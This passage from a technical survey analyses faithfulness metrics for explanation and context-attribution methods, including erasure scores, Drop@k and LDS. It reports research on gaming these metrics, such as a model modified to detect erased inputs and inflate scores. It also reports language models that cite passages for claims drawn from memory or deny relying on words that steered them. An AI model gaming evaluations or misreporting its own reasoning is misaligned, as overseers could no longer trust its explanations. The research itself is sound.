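Diagnosticity also depends on the removal threshold. On SST and AG News, the diagnosticity of the ordinary metrics rose at first and then fell as rationales got longer. Zhao and Aletras suggest it fell because long random selections contain enough evidence to be hard to beat. On MultiRC, a 30% threshold gives higher faithfulness scores than a 20% threshold but lower diagnosticity, so a high faithfulness score isn't a reason to choose a threshold.

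### Are real explanations better than random ones?

Diagnosticity is calculated the same way as a win rate against random selections. When gradient attributions lost to random selections, Basu and Chakraborty concluded that the attributions were unfaithful. In a study of diagnosticity, the same result counts against the metric, so the win rate alone can't show whether the fault lies with the attributions or the metric.

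The test penalises good metrics if attributions are often worse than random. If the attribution is worse in 30% of pairs, a perfect metric would have a measured diagnosticity of 70%, while a metric that always favoured the attribution method would get 100%.

The choice of methods can also favour some metrics. Zhou and Shah prove that word omission, which they call occlusion, gets the best possible score on the top-token flip. With two classes, if erasing any single token changes the prediction, so does erasing the token whose removal causes the largest drop. Word omission also gets a perfect score on a metric that correlates attribution scores with the drops caused by erasing single tokens. Completeness has a similar problem. Sarpong and Commey define it as attributions adding up to the prediction minus the baseline. Any method designed to satisfy completeness would score perfectly on a metric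 that checked only this sum, however the method divided the credit among tokens.

Random scores are also easy to beat. For a sentiment classifier, a metric that counted the adjectives among the top tokens would probably have high diagnosticity without running the model. A metric may also reliably measure the wrong thing. Shanklin and colleagues point out that reliability doesn't show that a metric specifies faithfulness appropriately.

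In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace random explanations with ones that are wrong by construction. They study explanations that language models write in words. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they give one copy of a model the false fact that she is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one is unfaithful to the other. The metric should give the higher score to the explanation that fits the copy being tested.

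In tests on four tasks, using models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, each of the seven metrics often failed to beat chance. Metrics with continuous scores did better than yes/no metrics, as one would expect from the effect of ties. The main experiments put the false facts in the prompt and used explanations written for the test, so the results depend on the models using those facts. The tests did not include comprehensiveness or sufficiency for input tokens, but the design could be adapted to them with two models that rely on different words in the same text.

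### Planted and absent signals

Another way to get a known answer is to control what the model can learn. Zhou and Shah gave the SST training texts random labels, then added words that revealed the new label. In one version they inserted a sentence such as "A total waste of time." In another they changed common words throughout the text, for example turning articles into "a" for one class and "the" for the other. A model can do well on these texts only by using the planted words.

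They measured precision, the share of planted words that an explanation ranks at the top. The table compares it with comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (in difference form) on the ordinary SST classifier. Higher values are better in every column.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Precision, inserted sentence | Precision, changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
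| SHAP (Shapley values) | 0.578 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Word omission | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradients | 0.218 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Plain gradients do far worse than the other attribution methods on the erasure metrics but find inserted sentences almost as well as LIME does. Zhou and Shah suggest a mismatch between the tests. Erasing "the" removes it without putting "a" in its place, so an erasure test never shows the model the evidence for the other class.

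This comparison is only suggestive because the first column comes from a different model. A direct test of a metric would score the explanations on the model trained with planted words. Even then, the model may not need every planted word. "Waste" alone could identify the inserted sentence, and a faithful explanation would then rank the other four words low.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, using ten random seeds for each. There was nothing to learn, so an unbiased attribution method should put its top score equally often at each position. On one dataset, which contained only full stops and commas, plain gradients had a position bias of 0.53 for BERT and integrated gradients had 0.11, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1.

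Sufficiency and comprehensiveness didn't reveal this bias. On a dataset of shuffled punctuation marks, the average scores of all six attribution methods were between −0.07 and 0.01. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two metrics can't detect such biases in models that haven't learned their task.

Much of this result may come from positive and negative changes cancelling in the average. The scores measure changes in the probability of the correct label, and here the labels are random. Suppose that erasing a token always raises the probability of the same class by 0.20. The correct label's probability then rises by 0.20 in half the texts and falls by 0.20 in the other half, so the average is zero even though the model reacts strongly. The changes cancel like this whenever the attributions don't depend on the label. Using the probability of the predicted class instead would be a fairer test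 of the metrics.

The bias is a clearer problem for diagnosticity. Chan and colleagues presumed that saliency maps based on plain gradients were more faithful than random scores. But a method that favours certain positions regardless of the content isn't faithful, even though its scores aren't random.

Chan and colleagues suggested testing metrics on a simple model, such as a linear regression, whose explanation is known exactly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did something similar with decision trees, but they scored only the supposedly perfect explanation. Also scoring damaged copies of it would test whether a metric can rank explanations. In the first of Edin and colleagues' linear models, for example, swapping the top two features in the explanation lowers AOPC from 0.75 to 0.725.

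AOPC passes this test for every linear model with positive weights and on/off features. But comprehensiveness and sufficiency always agree on such models, so the test can't help an evaluator choose between them. Choosing between them would require testing on a model with interactions, for which the correct list of scores is open to dispute.

### Searching for the best score

A metric may also fail because someone can raise the score without improving the explanation. Zhou and Shah tried this by using beam search to find the order of words that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and they used that order as the explanation. Edin and colleagues later used the same kind of search to find the limits of AOPC.

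On SST, the search scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 on sufficiency, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME. Keeping 100 orders at each step took 4.37 seconds per text, slightly less time than LIME. Keeping only one took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME on the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Zhou and Shah then looked for signs of overfitting:

- Other metrics: The search had the best result for the share of words erased before a flip (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME). For the top-word flip it was close to the best (25.0% against 26.4%).
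- Noise: After random changes to the order of the words, the search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of other methods but stayed the highest.
- Planted words: Precision was 0.67 for inserted sentences and 0.60 for changed words, which is comparable to LIME.

These results are reassuring, but most of the other metrics also delete words from the same texts, so they could share any fault caused by unnatural input. The study covers only one model and one dataset in detail.

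It did expose one bad metric, which restores words from least to most important and checks how steadily the probability rises. Random explanations scored best on it, with 0.599. This is probably because a good explanation restores the decisive words last, so the probability has no clear trend for most of the test, whereas a random order spreads the increase over many steps.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a neural network to produce image attributions that score well on deletion and insertion. Both metrics depend on sorting the pixels, which a network can't learn from directly, so they used a smooth approximation of sorting. They warn that optimising single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the classifier. To reduce this risk, they ranked larger regions, varied the grid defining them and penalised isolated peaks.

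The table compares the paper's method, AHA, with two others on one image classifier. TIS removes groups of image patches, and MDA searches for the best scores for each image separately. The last two columns show metrics that AHA wasn't trained on. Both multiply the image by its attribution scores, then one measures the average fall in the classifier's output and the other measures how often the output rises.

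| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average fall (lower is better) | Output rises (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| AHA, refined on each image | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.3% |

Refined AHA leads on the metrics it optimises but not on the other two. But it had the smallest average fall on a second classifier, so the evidence for overfitting is mixed. MDA does very badly on the last two metrics. This could be overfitting, or it could be because those metrics depend on the size of the attribution scores, while deletion and insertion depend only on their order. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for explanation quality.

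Optimising explanations for a metric is legitimate if the metric is sound, because a higher score is then a real improvement. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the definition of a good explanation would use LIME when a search finds a better one. Anyone who objects to the search result must object to the metric itself, and that objection would apply to every other method's score too.

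But if a method optimises a metric, a good score on that metric shows only that the optimisation worked. Zhou and Shah point out that any explanation method can be turned into a metric that ranks it first, by scoring explanations on how closely they match its output. Independent evidence has to come from information that the method can't use, just as a classifier can't see its test labels. Planted words provide such information. Zhou and Shah also recommend testing whether explanations help people with practical tasks, such as finding a false correlation that a model relies on.

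### Changing the model to raise the score

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, left the explanations alone and changed how the model responds to erased text. They added a second classifier that recognises whether an input is a complete text, only a rationale or a text without its rationale. The combined model then works as follows:

1. For a complete text, it returns the original model's output.
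2. For a rationale alone, it gives the predicted class a probability of 1.
3. For a text without its rationale, it gives that class a probability of 0.

Predictions and explanations for complete texts therefore stay the same, as long as the second classifier recognises them. But comprehensiveness on film reviews rises dramatically:

| Explanation | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
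| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random explanations of the modified model score higher than LIME's explanations of the original. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (in difference form) can't exceed 1. On average, it rose from 0.14 to 0.78 for film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 for BoolQ. The results for random explanations are identical on both datasets, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

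One could reply that the metric is correct, because the modified model does lose confidence when the rationale is missing. The mistake is to assume that a model's behaviour on erased text reveals how it handles complete text. This matters most when comparing models, especially when researchers train one of them to score well on these metrics. It matters much less when comparing explanation methods on a model that was not trained to recognise erasures.

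A separate evaluator model doesn't solve the problem. EVAL-X trains one on randomly masked texts to check whether a rationale contains enough evidence for the label. It is meant to catch rationales that merely encode the answer, for example by selecting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that got the best possible scores on it.

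### Combining metrics

Since no test has identified a single best metric, evaluators may want to combine several. The simplest way is to average each method's ranks, but this gives extra weight to metrics that are nearly the same. Suppose three versions of comprehensiveness, with different replacement rules, all rank three methods identically:

| Metric | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, deletion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
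| Comprehensiveness, mask token | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Comprehensiveness, zero vector | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of all four | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Mean with comprehensiveness counted once | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |

Method A wins if each version counts separately, and B wins if comprehensiveness counts once. To keep the number of versions from deciding the winner, the evaluator can average similar metrics first, then average the group scores. The metrics' formulas and their correlations across methods help to identify similar ones. In the document study by Saifullah and colleagues, a plain average would mostly repeat the ranking of the five strongly correlated metrics.

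Mean ranks also depend on which methods are in the comparison. If C drops out of the example and comprehensiveness counts once, A and B each have one first place and one second place. They tie at 1.50, although neither method has changed.

Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, propose a different way to combine rankings, called Meta-Rank. They tested eight attribution methods on images in 26 cases, each with a particular dataset, network and order of removal. If w is the share of cases in which method p ranks above method q, the two scores should satisfy:

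score(p) − score(q) = log(w / (1 − w))

Eight methods give 28 such equations, which usually can't all hold exactly. A least-squares solution makes each method's score proportional to its average log-odds against the others. Log-odds give extra weight to winning almost every case. Going from 13 wins to 14 out of 26 adds 0.15, while going from 24 to 25 adds 0.73. A method that wins every case would have infinite log-odds, so the formula needs a correction.

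Input times gradient came first with 2.32, and integrated gradients came second with 2.07. A difference of 0.25 corresponds to winning about 56% of cases. With only 26 cases, that is weak evidence for a real lead. The cases also aren't independent, because ten of them use the same dataset of aerial images.

The combined ranking also hides large differences between settings. When Duan and colleagues compared rankings for different networks on the same dataset, only two of 18 pairs had a Spearman correlation above 0.8. Five of 18 pairs did when they compared rankings for the same network on different datasets. The overall winner may therefore be a poor choice for a particular model.

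Metrics can differ in similar ways, so it is better to report separate ranks for comprehensiveness and sufficiency and let readers choose the one that fits their use.

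## Scoring evidence selected by or for large language models

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also score the evidence behind a large language model's written answer. The model often answers from several passages retrieved by a search system, and the explanation consists of some of these passages or sentences from them. Removing a whole sentence damages the text less than removing scattered words. Because a written answer has no single predicted class, evaluators either measure how likely the model is to still write its original answer, or have it write a new answer and compare the two.

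### Scoring the original answer

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defined two scores for a fixed answer. The evaluator removes passages from the prompt and records the probability the model gives to each token of the original answer. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. It is usually tiny (50 tokens at 0.9 each give 0.005), so evaluators use its logarithm.

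Drop@k is comprehensiveness on this scale, and higher is better:

Drop@k = log p(answer, all passages) − log p(answer, all but the top k)

The leave-one-out attribution method applies word omission to whole passages. By definition, no method can beat it at k = 1, but it can do badly at k = 2 if two passages contain the same fact.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the attribution scores. The evaluator keeps random subsets of the passages, adds up the attribution scores of the passages in each subset, and computes Spearman's rho between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities. Suppose three passages have scores of 5, 2 and 1:

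| Passages kept | Sum of scores | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | −2.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | −2.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | −8.0 |
| 3 | 1 | −9.5 |

Only the top two subsets are in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.80. ContextCite, the attribution method from the same paper, fits a linear model to the effects of random removals. It therefore trains on almost the same task that LDS tests, which gives it an advantage on this metric.

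Published drops can be on very different scales. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens. In one of its tests, ContextCite has a Drop@3 of 0.802, compared with 0.107 for random selections. Studies that sum the log-probabilities over the tokens report drops above 100 for ContextCite.

### Log-probability and probability

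Suppose two models answer "The museum opened in 1931" from five passages, and an explanation selects one of them. Model B already knows the date. The table gives invented natural log-probabilities for the answer:

| Passages in the prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all five | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| none | −10.0 | −2.5 |
| only the selected one | −3.0 | −2.1 |
| all but the selected one | −8.0 | −2.4 |

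The usual formulas, with log-probabilities in place of probabilities, give these scores:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when the selected passage is removed | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Sufficiency, difference form (lower is better) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Null difference | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The raw drop is 15 times larger for model A, although the selected passage accounts for a similar share of the passages' total contribution in both models. Model B could almost give the answer without any passages, so removing one has little effect. The empty-prompt reference corrects for this, but dividing by a small null difference magnifies errors. An error of 0.1 in the log-probability without the selected passage changes normalised comprehensiveness by about 0.01 for model A and 0.20 for model B.

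Model A's four log-probabilities correspond to probabilities of 0.135, 0.00005, 0.050 and 0.0003. Using these probabilities instead of the log-probabilities raises normalised comprehensiveness from 0.75 to almost 1 and lowers normalised sufficiency from 0.88 to 0.37. The scores change because differences in log-probability measure ratios of probabilities. Removing the selected passage divides the answer's probability by about 400, and removing all five divides it by about 3,000, but both leave a probability close to zero. Keeping only the selected passage lowers the log-probability by just 1.0, which is a 63% drop in probability.

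An answer's log-probability is also a sum over its tokens, so longer answers tend to have larger drops and count for more in a dataset average. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length but can hide a large drop confined to a few tokens. If the museum answer has 12 tokens and only the date depends on the passage, model A's drop of 6.0 becomes 0.5 per token.

### Scoring a newly written answer

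A fixed answer has another disadvantage, which is that the model may no longer favour the original wording but still say the same thing. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* therefore lets the model write new text and compares it with a sentence from the original. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, scores how well the new text supports that sentence:

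- Generative sufficiency is the support when the model writes from the selected evidence alone (higher is better).
- Generative comprehensiveness is the support when the model writes from everything else (lower is better, because the score measures what remains, not what was lost).
- The faithfulness gap is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness (higher is better).

In the study, models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. ESCI is the study's own method, and string matching selects facts that share words with the target sentence. The last column uses the original sentence's log-probability, scaled so that an empty prompt scores 0 and the full prompt scores 1.

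| Selection | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Gap | Gap, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| ESCI | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.07 | −0.15 |
| String matching | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.65 | −0.24 | −0.18 |

After the selected facts are removed, the new text still supports the original sentence fairly well. The study explains that models can write plausible text from memory, which limits how far comprehensiveness can fall. The scoring may also contribute, because the entailment model has only two labels, "supports" and "contradicts", so a biography that omits a fact needn't score close to 0. Applying the same scoring to text written from an empty prompt would show how much of the remaining support occurs without any evidence.

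The gap also depends on the size of the selection. If every fact contributed separately to the log-probability, a selection with 42% of the evidence would have a sufficiency of 0.42 and a comprehensiveness of 0.58, so its gap would be negative. The random selections come close to these values, with 0.42 and 0.60 on the log-probability version. A negative gap may therefore mean only that the selection contains less than half of the evidence. The study keeps every sentence with a positive attribution score, so different methods select different amounts of evidence.

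Llama's own explanations score much better than random selections on entailment, but only slightly better on log-probability.

### Random and oracle passages

If the explanation selects a single passage, the evaluator can find the largest possible drop by removing each passage in turn. This takes one run per passage, far fewer than searching for the best removal order. In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024) call the passage with the largest drop the oracle and compare attribution methods with both this passage and a random one.

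The table gives their drops for answers by Qwen2 7B on two question-answering datasets. The corrected columns give the chance-corrected score, calculated here from the average drops.

| Method | Drop, QuoteSum | Corrected | Drop, VERI-GRAN | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 0.81 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Attention | 4.08 | 0.58 | 2.39 | 0.58 |
| Gradients | 5.70 | 0.87 | 3.47 | 0.86 |
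| Similarity of internal representations | 5.85 | 0.90 | 3.47 | 0.86 |
| Attention with grammatical analysis | 6.17 | 0.96 | 3.48 | 0.86 |
| Oracle | 6.41 | 1 | 4.03 | 1 |

Attention's corrected scores are the same on VERI-GRAN and QuoteSum, although its uncorrected scores are much worse on VERI-GRAN. Ding and colleagues' method, which adds grammatically related words to the attention analysis, has a clear lead on QuoteSum and almost none on VERI-GRAN.

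The oracle is less useful when passages repeat each other, because its drop may then be close to the random drop. Ding and colleagues also tested only parts of answers that another method had identified as sensitive to the context. This excludes many claims the model could have made from memory. For those claims, the range between the random and oracle drops would be narrow.

### What the model already knows

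In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) changed three language models' knowledge directly by training them further on cybersecurity texts, and compared attributions before and after. Their test set has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the training texts and three from texts the models hadn't been trained on. Without the passages, Llama 3 8B answered 42.2% of the questions correctly before this training and 76.6% afterwards.

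Their attribution preservation score (APS) combines the quality of a selection with the stability of the ranking. Quality combines utility and removal impact, which are normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness with the original model's accuracy in place of probabilities:

quality = √(utility × removal impact)

Stability measures how similar the rankings of passages are before and after training, with most of the weight on the top ranks. Then:

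APS = 2 × quality × stability / (quality + stability)

The table compares four attribution methods on Llama 3 8B. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, TracLLM searches smaller and smaller groups of passages, and TokenShapley computes Shapley values from the model's internal representations. Quality and APS are for k = 1. TyDi QA contains questions about Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Drop@1, TyDi QA | LDS, TyDi QA | Quality | Stability | APS |
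|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

TracLLM rises from third place on Drop@1 and LDS to first on APS. Trinh and colleagues conclude that metrics based on the answer's likelihood are not enough. But they calculated APS on the cybersecurity questions and the other two metrics on different datasets, so the difference in datasets could also explain the change in rank. The quality scores for Llama are also coarse. For every method except TokenShapley, the utility and removal scores are all multiples of one eighth after rounding, so a change in one or two answers could alter the ranking.

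Drop@k can also rank methods differently depending on k. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, AttriBoT leads ContextCite with Llama 3 8B at k = 1 (49.9 to 47.5) but trails at k = 3 (84.3 to 88.0). This fits AttriBoT's design, which estimates the effect of removing one passage at a time. But on the study's three main datasets, ContextCite leads at every k with this model. Exact leave-one-out couldn't score lower than another method at k = 1 under the same conditions, so AttriBoT's approximation may have chosen the wrong passage in many cases.

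Stability ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across models and methods. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.33 on this measure, so some rankings after training had almost nothing in common with the earlier ones. Without a comparison model trained on unrelated texts, it's unclear how much of this change came from the new knowledge rather than from additional training in general.

A change in ranking can be correct. If a model has learned a fact and no longer needs the passage, a lower attribution score accurately reflects the passage's effect on the output. Trinh and colleagues want the explanation to convey something different, with a passage keeping its credit if its content supports the answer, even when the model also learned that content in training. Under either specification, we can't tell from a low score alone whether the passage is irrelevant or the model already knows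 what it says.

Another way to control for prior knowledge is to use facts that no model can know. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs reasoning tasks about real people, companies and dates with versions that have the same structure but invented names and dates. An evaluator could compare explanation methods on both versions. But changing the names and dates may affect more than recall. When models failed on the invented version, they rarely gave the answer to the real one, so stored answers were not the main cause of failure.

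### Evidence that a model names for its own answer

Language models can also cite passages as they write. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score these citations by adding the drop in log-probability when the cited sentences are removed to the change when only those sentences remain. The full-prompt term cancels:

score = log p(answer, only the cited text) − log p(answer, all but the cited text)

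This score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency in difference form. For the museum answer, it is 6.0 − 1.0 = 5.0 for model A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for model B, so it gives little guidance on answers the model already knows.

Chuang and colleagues sampled ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest score, which raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. This F1 measures whether the cited text supports the statement, as judged by GPT-4o, so the improvement doesn't show that the model used that text. They also had to limit citation length and balance it in training, because a model could otherwise learn to cite more text instead of better text.

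Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a citation that supports a statement from one that the model relied on. They took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, and added them to other documents. When the model answered again, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. They take this as a sign that the model finds an answer first and then looks for matching text. Because the documents were altered to attract citations, and the added phrase may have influenced the new answer, the 57% isn't the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

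Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, use a more direct test. They replace a date or number in every retrieved passage with a false one and ask the question again. They count a claim as coming from memory if the model repeats the original value, and from the passages if it gives the false one. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of claims came from memory. The four largest models cited a source for 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as for claims based on the passages.

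Abbas and colleagues measured how often a score ranks a claim from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages, where 0.5 is chance. Erasure scores barely detected claims from memory. Removing one passage at a time gave 0.54 to 0.67, and ContextCite gave 0.51 on the one model they tested it with. Entailment checks were also at chance. The best signals compared the model's output at the disputed value with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. Similar comparisons over the whole sentence averaged 0.67 to 0.70.

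Even the best signals mostly show what the model knew rather than what it used. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but in 191 of these cases it followed the altered passage. The test also creates a conflict that ordinary answers don't have. Changing a date by 2 to 5 years gave a memory rate of 4.6% for this model, while changing it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. The rate therefore depends partly on how believable the false value is, and a model might use a passage but still reject an absurd date in it.

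In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed each word of the prompt in turn and selected those that changed the response's average log-probability by at least 0.1 per token. They then asked the models whether the response depended on each selected word, meaning whether its claim or numbers would change. The models answered no for 9.1% to 68.0% of these words, depending on the model and dataset. Some of these answers may be correct, because log-probability does not measure whether the claim or numbers change. Over 100 tokens, a fall of 0.1 per token divides the probability of the exact response by about 22,000, but the model could still reach the same answer in other words.

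A model can also explain its decision by making an edit to the input that is meant to change it. The evaluator can test this by running the model on the edited text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often made edits that changed their decisions. Guiding the edits with a rationale made them smaller and closer to what people would mark as evidence, but less faithful.
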